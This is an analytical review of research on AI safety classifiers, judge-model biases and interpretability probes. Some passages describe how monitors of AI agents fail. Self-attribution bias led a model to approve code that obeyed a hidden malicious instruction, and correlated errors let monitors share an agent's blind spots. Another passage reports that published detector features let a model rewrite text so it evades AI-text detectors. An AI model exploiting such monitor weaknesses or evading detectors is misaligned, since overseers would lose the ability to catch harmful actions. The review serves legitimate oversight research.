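| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 |

The smaller HaloGuard had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. This is a strong result for its size, since the other guards had up to 27 billion parameters.

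However, some of these benchmarks contain familiar kinds of data, because the developers modelled the style of their own prompts on prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis. The largest gains were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. On OpenAI Moderation, which is not among the listed sources, the smaller guard led by 2.7 points.

The report also does not isolate the effect of the pairs. The developers could do this by training a second guard on the same data, but with unrelated harmless prompts in place of the counterparts. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that the improvement came from the detailed categories, the amount of data or the realistic style.

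The developers argue that many of the remaining errors are mistakes in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 apparent failures and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them, for example where a request for a joke about men was labelled harmful. Correcting these labels lowered the smaller guard's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the reviewers judged each case by the same policies used to generate the training data, so the corrected figure partly measures how well the guard learned its developers' definition of harm.

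Balancing the languages did not fully remove that shortcut. In a multilingual test, the smaller guard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger guard still flagged more than half in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to a low share of harmful examples in these languages. That explanation does not fit its own figures, because the share was even lower for the European group and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard made far fewer such mistakes.

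## Do features proposed by a language model match those chosen by experts?

A language model can propose features as well as measure them, which would spare experts much of the work. In one comparison, a model's features predicted people's preferences almost as accurately as the experts' features did. But many of the model's features described style, punctuation or length. In malware detection, some models chose features that worked less well than a random selection. If the same model also measures every feature, its biases can affect all of them.

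### How a model proposes features

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, developed a method that finds features in plain language without human supervision. They tested it on HH-RLHF and SHP, the two collections that Go and colleagues had used for their compositional preference models. From each, they took 1,000 answers that people had preferred to an alternative. The method has four steps:

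1. GPT-4o compares one answer with five others picked at random and lists five features that set it apart, each in ten words or fewer. Repeating this for every answer gives 5,000 candidates.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the candidates into 1,000 groups with similar meanings, and the method keeps one at random from each group.
3. GPT-4o reads each answer and marks which features apply, ten at a time. The method drops any feature that applies to fewer than 5% of the answers.
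4. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the names of the features that apply to an answer and tries to predict the answer's words. The method keeps the features that help it most.

The last step measures success by perplexity. If the model gives probability pₜ to the word or word piece that actually comes at position t, the perplexity of an answer with T positions is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

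A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. If knowing that the answer "uses a first-person perspective" raised each probability to 0.5, perplexity would fall to 2. The method adds the feature that lowers average perplexity the most, then repeats the search with that feature included until it has 50 features.

This selection uses people's preferences only in that all the answers were preferred ones. The researchers use preferences more directly afterwards, when they build a preference model from the features much as Go and colleagues did, with GPT-4o rating the answers.

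### Accuracy and robustness

The table compares the discovered features with Go and colleagues' 14 features. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs for which the model predicted the preferred answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer selected by the model over a random alternative.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
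| 14 from experts | 68.9 | 65.9 | 81 | 56.2 |
| 5 discovered | 63.6 | 61.9 | 83 | 65.1 |
| 14 discovered | 65.5 | 65.8 | 82 | 68.5 |
| 50 discovered | 68.1 | 67.9 | 80 | 55 |

With 14 features each, the experts' set was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the discovered set on HH-RLHF and about equally accurate on SHP. With more features, the discovered set became more accurate than the experts' on SHP, but it was still less accurate on HH-RLHF even with 50.

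Going from 14 to 50 features on SHP raised accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the win rate by 13.5 points. People wrote the replies in SHP, but the language model Flan-T5 wrote the answers in the win-rate test, so the added features may have captured cues that were useful only for human replies. The drop could also be partly noise, which is hard to judge because Bravansky and colleagues give no margins of error for the win rates.

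To measure robustness, the researchers compared the scores from two copies of each preference model, as Go and colleagues had done. The gap between scores was similar for expert and discovered features on HH-RLHF. On SHP, it was smaller for the discovered features, and smallest with only five. They suggest that people's choices in SHP are so variable that models with more features fit noise and spurious correlations.

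The five-feature model was also the least accurate, and its features may have been poor. The first five on the published SHP list are indirect messaging through brevity, a personal experience, minimal detail, a final character that is not a letter, and no question mark in the title (although Reddit replies have no titles). If the model used these five, its two copies may have agreed only because they relied on the same superficial cues.

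On SHP, a set of 14 features that includes a final punctuation mark and a missing question mark predicted preferences as accurately as 14 features that experts had chosen for their relevance to good answers. Much of the compositional model's accuracy on SHP may therefore come from properties that many different lists would capture, such as length and detail, rather than from the experts' choices. A model that used only word count would be a useful comparison.

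### Readable features can be shortcuts

Because the preference model is linear, its weights show which features matter most. On HH-RLHF, "includes educational content" had the largest weight, 0.283, and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" had a weight of 0.206. On SHP, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" had the largest weight, 0.217. "Provides minimal detail and context" had a weight of −0.172 and "is longer and more detailed" had a weight of 0.170, so the model rewarded length and detail through two features.

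People may have good reason to prefer a longer answer, such as when it covers more of the question. But length becomes a shortcut if a chatbot can raise its score by adding words that contribute nothing. Developers can use a feature's clear name to decide what to test, but they can't tell from the name whether the feature will stay reliable.

A feature's correlation with preferences does not show that people value the feature itself. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are helpful and that people prefer exactly those 500. Careful writers tend to organise their answers, so 90% of the helpful answers have clear sections, compared with 20% of the others. People then prefer 450 of the 550 answers with sections (82%) and 50 of the 450 without (11%). The correlation between sections and preference is 0.70, even though nobody chose an answer because of its sections. If a chatbot learned to put sections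 in everything, they would no longer distinguish helpful answers from unhelpful ones. To find out whether sections matter in themselves, researchers would have to add them to existing answers without changing the content and ask people again which answers they prefer.

Selection by reconstruction has a different weakness: it may favor features that affect many words. Telling a model that an answer has sections helps it predict headings and line breaks, which lowers perplexity. Telling it that the answer is factually correct may help much less, because correcting a wrong date leaves most of the surrounding words unchanged. Factual correctness is on the experts' list but on neither list of 50 discovered features.

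Some discovered features also describe a single answer instead of a general quality. The HH-RLHF list includes "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits" and "lacks detailed comparisons to other building collapses". The 5% rule doesn't remove these because it only removes rare features, and nearly every answer lacks a description of olive oil. Before training the preference models, the researchers left out features whose ratings hardly varied, which probably removed many of these.

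Studies of rubrics, the lists of criteria that model judges use to grade answers, have found similar gaps. *RubricBench* (2026) found that model-written rubrics contained more unnecessary rules than human ones. In one example, the task was not feasible as described. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, but the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries, so a misleading answer passed. The best method, which started from high-level criteria written by people, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. For medical questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics missed the detailed clinical criteria in human ones.

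Omissions matter because judges who follow a rubric are more likely to overlook qualities it leaves out, according to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025). *Rubricon* (2026) automatically fills gaps in generated rubrics and removes misleading criteria, but still recommends expert review. Experts would then avoid most of the writing but still decide which criteria are relevant.

### Malware and tabular data

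Malware detection is a harder test of a model's knowledge, because statistical methods can already select features from labelled examples. In *LLM-FS*, Gill, Haneef K and Madhu Kumar (2026) asked language models to score 2,381 properties of program files for their usefulness in detecting malware. The prompt gave summary statistics for each property, including its average in malware and in benign programs, so the models did not have to rely on knowledge alone. The researchers then trained classifiers on the 341 highest-scoring properties. The table shows accuracy (%) for two kinds of classifier.

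| Who or what selected the features | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Extra Trees, a statistical method | 95.4 | 96.5 |

In Gill and colleagues' experiments, the best language model came close to Extra Trees with one classifier but not with the other, and two models did worse than random selection. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that language models match or outperform traditional methods.

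GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had identical results on every performance measure, so they may have led to the same selection. One possible cause is a rule that replaced any invalid answer with a neutral score of 0.5. If most of a model's answers were invalid, the selection would depend largely on the order of the list. The researchers write that invalid answers were rare, but they do not explain the identical results.

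Random selection did so well that knowledge could have improved the results only slightly. The test programs also came from the same collection as the training programs. A model's knowledge might be more useful on newer malware, where statistics from old samples can be misleading, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, tested a language model's knowledge under distribution shift, using tables of medical, financial and other data. Their method uses the model to suggest weights for features already in the table. The method gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The impact of smoking on stroke is", and reads off the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these are 0.24 and 0.06, the suggested weight is log(0.24/0.06), or about 1.4. The method repeats this with differently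 worded sentences and uses the average as the starting estimate for the weight. The spread, which shows how consistent the model is, determines how easily the training data can change that estimate.

The researchers removed some groups from the training data and tested on the whole population. Compared with ordinary regression, the suggested weights improved results on 13 of 15 datasets and recovered 42% of the lost performance on average. For example, if removing the groups lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.70, recovering 42% of the loss would raise it to 0.742. Fourteen of the datasets are public, so the language model's training data may have included them. One advantage of this method over restricting a classifier to chosen features is that fitting to the data can still correct a mistaken belief.

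Other studies let a language model create new features from the columns of a table. *LLM-FE* (2025) reports that such features improved three kinds of predictor. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, found gains of up to 10.52% with few training examples, but reliability varied greatly between datasets.

### One model measuring every feature

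A linear formula can average out many small errors if the errors are independent. Suppose 14 features each have a weight of 0.1, and each rating is typically wrong by half a point. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is 0.1 × √14 × 0.5, or about 0.19. But if a model rates every long answer half a point too high on all 14 features, the errors add up to 0.1 × 14 × 0.5 = 0.7. The formula would then favor long answers even if no feature measured length.

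Fitting the weights to people's choices can correct some of this. Go and colleagues included a direct count of length as a feature, so their formula could subtract a bonus for long answers. But the formula can only learn the right correction for the kinds of answers in its training data.

Many language models used as judges favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Ten of the twelve models tested chose the longer answer more often than people did, though the size of the bias varied by criterion and language.

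Specific criteria may reduce the problem. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded answers against a rubric, and longer answers to the same question scored higher. But two models that wrote the answers had almost equal mean scores, 0.875 for the one averaging about 230 characters and 0.868 for the one averaging about 520. The study concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, which often makes an answer longer. The comparison does not fully rule out a length bias, because the wordier model's answers may have been slightly worse but gained points for length. Padding the same answers with empty sentences would be a more direct test.

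A second shared error is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on others. Bravansky and colleagues may have encouraged it by asking GPT-4o to rate five features in one request. *Curse of Knowledge* describes the effect in model judges, but people show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly ratings of different traits correlated after accounting for each essay's quality. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for model judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Replacing the model with a single human rater would therefore not have removed the halo effect.

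Some researchers ask about each criterion separately to avoid it, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. But when Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges to explain their verdicts, separating the criteria lowered every judge's agreement with people. A rubric's wording can also cause errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which minor changes to a rubric altered safety judges' verdicts on the same behaviour.

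### Judges and their own model family

Judges also tend to be lenient towards text from their own model or its close relatives, even on criteria with a definite answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether answers met criteria that a program can check, such as containing no commas or passing a test of computer code. They calculated

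ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On instructions such as the one about commas, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The mistakes in its own code might have been harder to spot than those in weaker models' code. When the researchers compared only programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups.

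Named criteria do not seem to prevent this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compared medical answers, judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges did, by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one. Pombal and colleagues found less bias when judges assessed criteria than when they chose between two answers. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias further but did not remove it.

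Not every experiment finds that models favour their own output. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), monitors read accounts written by a Qwen model, and a monitor using that same model gained no more from them than one using a DeepSeek model.

An agent that checks its own actions may also underestimate their risk. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same action either in a new conversation or directly after the model had taken it. Models often gave lower risk ratings when they had just taken the action. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. When models rated whether code was correct, AUC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 when they wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

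Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, but where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more. The effect was also weaker for another model's actions. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the effect. Presenting each action to the monitor in a new conversation avoids this bias, even if the monitor and the agent are the same model.

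### Shared blind spots

A new conversation does not help if the monitor fails to recognise the harm for the same reason as the agent. This may partly explain GPT-5's results on code. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging the program, even if it does not favour its own work.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. After accounting for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models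 also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

These overlaps affect how models judge each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

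*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger overlap in forecasting, but its figures are weak evidence that the models share blind spots. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened and two models made unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

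Models from the same family thus seem to share more errors, but choosing a monitor from another company removes only part of the overlap. The evidence comes mostly from exam questions, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for harmful actions. Researchers could measure it by collecting actions that experts consider harmful and asking the monitored model to judge each one in a new conversation. Suppose the model fails to recognise 100 of 1,000. A monitor that misses 10% of all the actions would miss about 10 of those 100 if its errors were independent. If it missed 60, most of the model's honest mistakes would get past it, even though it detected 90% of the actions overall.

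## Are features found inside a model less prone to shortcuts?

Classifiers built on features found inside a language model have usually been no better at avoiding shortcuts than ordinary probes. A sparse autoencoder can break a model's activations into thousands of features, most of which another model can describe in a few words. Researchers hoped that a probe using only a few of these features would not rely on accidental cues in its training data, but in the two main tests, such probes usually did worse on unfamiliar data than probes that used all the activations. The descriptions did help researchers notice shortcuts, and two other studies report better results on unfamiliar data.

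### How sparse autoencoders find features

Bravansky and colleagues had a language model propose features by reading texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds features in the activations that a model computes as it reads. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so an SAE rewrites the activations as a much longer list of feature values, almost all of them zero. Its encoder turns the activations x into feature values h, and its decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the activations. In the version that Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises

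loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

The squared difference penalises a poor approximation, and the sum penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

Each feature has a direction in the space of activations. Suppose the activation vector x is (2, 1) and all directions have length 1. Two features along the axes can reproduce x with values of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. A single feature along (2, 1) reproduces x equally well with a value of √5, about 2.24, so its penalty is lower. Training therefore tends to produce features for combinations of activations that often occur together. Many of these combinations correspond to something a person would recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. A language model then describes each feature from passages in which the feature is active.

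Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built probes on a small number of these features. For each feature, they calculated how much its average value differed between the two classes in the training data:

difference = |average of hᵢ in class 1 − average of hᵢ in class 0|

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and combined them using logistic regression. For example, a feature that averages 3.1 on harmful prompts and 0.4 on harmless ones has a difference of 2.7.

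In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain why such a probe might resist shortcuts. They had expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity. If an SAE had a feature for each concept, a probe could use those few features and would have little capacity to learn anything else. An ordinary probe has a separate weight for each of several thousand activations, so it can also learn many weak stylistic patterns in a dataset.

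However, the training labels determine which features enter the small probe. If most harmful examples end in a full stop and most harmless ones do not, a feature for full stops will differ greatly between the two groups, and the probe will include it. Using few features limits how many cues a probe can learn, but does not ensure that those cues are related to harm.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

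Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and used the model's activations at the last token.

They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help a developer who already had other methods. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and picked the one with the best AUC on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates, picked again, and compared the two choices on test data.

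With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had not expected a gain here, because an SAE's approximation loses some information, but they had hoped for one when training was harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average.

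The researchers also altered the test data for eight tasks by changing the language of some texts, altering the spelling of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these tests. Eight tasks and one SAE are too few to show that SAE probes are generally less robust, but the results include no sign of the expected advantage.

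An earlier test at Anthropic, by Bricken and colleagues (2024), had slightly favoured SAE probes. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. The researchers therefore trained another kind of ordinary probe, which combines the activations xₜ of all tokens:

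score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where a = softmax(x₁·q, x₂·q, …)

The learned weights q determine how much each token counts, and v determines its contribution to the score. With these probes among the candidates, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their wins had depended on a weak baseline. In a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to improve the baseline.

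### The living-room feature

One of the eight altered tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single SAE feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on this task, but only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active for the English phrase than for any translation, and was not active at all for the French one.

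The feature had seemed to represent a kind of room, but it depended on the English words for it, a shortcut that the description didn't mention. Dugan and colleagues explain how a description can miss such a dependence. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the description will probably mention only "Tom", and a check on the same sample will confirm it. When they informally tested some of their own descriptions, about half were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

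Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious features would help. They chose three altered tasks on which SAE probes had done poorly and, for each task, took the eight features that best separated the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features. OpenAI's o1 then ranked them by relevance based on the descriptions, and was told to rank features lower if they were likely to fail on the altered data. For the living-room task, o1 ranked the feature for mentions of living rooms first and the one for materials for scientific experiments last.

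Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised AUC on the altered data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a task about questions and answers. The paper contradicts itself on the third task, recognising politicians. It reports that pruning raised AUC by 0.077, but treats this as evidence that the probe needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC from familiar to altered data, so the researchers conclude that spurious features were not its main cause. They think the relevant features did not carry over to the altered data.

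Their conclusion applies to features that look irrelevant from their descriptions. In the living-room task, o1's first choice was the feature that failed in French, so this kind of pruning could not have removed the problem. Some descriptions were also wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a person choosing features by description would probably have discarded it.

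### The punctuation shortcut

Another of the 113 tasks was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single SAE feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. This incidental formatting difference had a large effect because the probes used only the last token.

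For a cue that is simply present or absent, AUC is one half plus half the difference between the classes. If 80% of the AI texts and 16% of the human ones ended in a full stop (both figures are invented), the final character alone would give

AUC = 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.82

A developer could remove the cue by trimming the end of every text, but a user could also defeat the detector by adding a space.

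The SAE feature made the shortcut easy to see but did not keep the probe from using it. An ordinary probe could reveal the shortcut too, since the researchers' logistic regression probe gave its highest scores to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use, partly because a public website already lists descriptions and examples for many features. They also think the ordinary method would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important, because it shows what drives the probe as a whole, while an SAE probe lists its features separately.

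Readable features also helped reveal wrong labels. In CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to be right where it differed from the labels. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, this feature alone was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression. A classifier with one feature has little capacity to learn individual labelling mistakes. But overall accuracy was about the same for all three classifiers, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

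### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a task that matters for monitoring. They used harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model comply, to some harmful prompts. They added instructions to others that made the request harmless, such as asking only how many words it contained. Dangerous words alone were therefore not enough for a probe to label a prompt correctly.

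There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples of unfamiliar kinds. These test examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as one to put the text in capital letters.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all activations | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| SAE, 5 to 50 features | Almost perfect | Usually slightly worse than ordinary |
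| SAE, best single feature | Worse than ordinary | Worse than ordinary, sometimes only slightly |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, that ordinary probes would do better on familiar prompts and SAE probes on unfamiliar ones. They suspected that their SAEs' training had included too little chat, so they trained them further on conversations. This improved the SAE probes but did not close the gap with ordinary probes. Part of the gap came from lost information, since an ordinary probe did slightly worse when it used the SAE's approximation of the activations instead of the originals.

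However, an SAE had also helped the ordinary probe by exposing a shortcut in the data. In an early version, a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only Alpaca contained questions and all the harmful prompts were instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned them too. This cleaning may partly explain why it did so much better than Wang and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar prompts.

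Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the SAE probes failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the SAE may have failed to find that concept. They concluded that SAEs were less promising than they had hoped and moved to other research. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, by the end of 2025, the team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems directly.

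### Choosing features by their meaning

In a comment on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of this conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make small probes generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers benefit from depending on few concepts. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would have people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features.

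In earlier work on classifying short biographies, where gender was a misleading cue, Marks and colleagues found SAE features related to gender and removed them from the classifier. They needed no labelled examples that separated gender from the correct answer, which helps when such examples are hard to collect. But a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had expected, which makes him less confident that the approach will work on more complicated misleading cues. He still argues that interpretability could in principle solve this kind of problem, and that almost no other technique has a chance.

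Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons as features, without training an SAE. Either a Claude agent or a similarity search selected neurons by meaning, based on their descriptions and the passages that activated them most. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the method needs no labelled examples, it cannot learn a cue from a badly constructed training set. But a neuron can still respond to something narrower than its description, as the living-room feature did.

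### Personal data at Rakuten

A commercial project had more success with SAE probes. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter out this data without training on its users' real messages, so Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

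The SAE probes, which Rakuten put into use, missed less personal data in the real messages than ordinary probes did, and their performance dropped much less between synthetic and real data. They also reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find the personal data.

This is evidence that SAE features can help under distribution shift, but it does not support the idea that using few features helps, because Goodfire's classifier received all 32,768 of the SAE's features. The company suggests that its results may differ from earlier ones because the shift was larger, the SAE was smaller relative to the model, the probes judged single tokens instead of whole prompts, or much of the text was in Japanese. The last possibility fits its results on synthetic data, where SAE probes did better than ordinary ones in Japanese and in the mixed set, but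 not in English alone.

The project also included a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. It found as many items as the SAE probes when a correct answer had to match the item's exact boundaries, and more when covering half of the item was enough. Good results on real messages therefore did not require features found inside a model. According to Goodfire, the advantage of probes is that a developer can add new ones cheaply without affecting those already in use.

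### Auditable detectors of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues compared hand-built features, a fine-tuned model and SAE features for detecting AI-written text. They trained all the detectors on the same 610,000 documents from COLING, a collection that includes text from 41 language models. The hand-built detector used over 930 style features, including punctuation, parts of speech and transition words. The fine-tuned detector was a version of Gemma 2 2B.

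For the SAE detectors, the researchers took features from four layers of the model and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe them. To check each description, Gemini used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. The researchers kept only features whose predicted and actual responses had a rank correlation above 0.7, then combined them using logistic regression. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate. RAID is a separate collection.

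| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuned model | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 96.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| SAE features of the original model | 75.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| Same, with the SAE trained further on COLING | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |

The detector with hand-built features caught about the same share of texts in all three tests, but always a smaller share than the fine-tuned model, even after the fine-tuned model's rate had dropped by almost half. The hand-built features may have kept the detector from learning shortcuts, but they may also have prevented it from learning many other useful patterns.

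SAE features of the original model did best on unfamiliar texts, but the SAE may not be the reason. A detector using SAE features of the fine-tuned model lost as much accuracy on those texts as the fine-tuned model itself, so turning that model's activations into readable features did not remove whatever misleading cues it had learned. The large difference in results between the two sets of SAE features suggests that fine-tuning caused much of the problem. An ordinary probe on the original model's activations would show how much the SAE contributed, but the published comparison does not include one.

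Limiting a detector to features with accurate descriptions sometimes also lowered its detection rate. On the COLING test set, the detector that used the original model and an unmodified SAE caught 81.8% of AI-written texts with all its features, but 61.3% with only the accurately described ones. For the SAE with further training, the restriction made almost no difference.

Many of the features that mattered most look like shortcuts. With the unmodified SAE, the top features for COLING included signs of web code and standard text from software licences, which indicate a document's topic more than its author. Yet this detector did better on unfamiliar texts than the fine-tuned model. The new test sets may have had some of the same differences in topic, in which case the features would fail only under a larger shift.

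The researchers saw an even clearer warning in a collection of peer reviews. Part of the problem was that the reviews were too easy to classify. Every detector trained on them, including the one with hand-built features, was almost perfect on similar reviews. One important feature responded to double colons after bold section headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Dugan and colleagues do not think developers should automatically remove such features, because a formatting habit that a model keeps in every setting is legitimate evidence. Developers can test on other kinds of text to see whether the model keeps the habit, and a readable description of the feature shows them what to test.

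To check whether the descriptions reflected what the detectors used, the researchers had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. For peer reviews, the correlation between a feature's calculated importance and the effect of removing it was 0.69 to 0.81. For COLING it was 0.36 to 0.62, so the explanations were less dependable on the more varied texts.

Readable features are also useful to someone trying to evade a detector. When Gemini received only a general request to make AI-written documents sound more human, at most 8.7% of them got past an SAE detector. When it received a list of the features the detector used, updated over three rounds of rewriting, 60% to 100% did. A company that published such a list so that people could challenge its decisions would also be giving it to attackers.

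### Translating activations into text

SAE features form a fixed vocabulary, and a person or model still has to interpret them. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations directly in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average error

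loss = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The researchers first train both models on summaries of text, which helps keep the descriptions readable. They measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers, which was 0.6 to 0.8 for their systems. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average activations.

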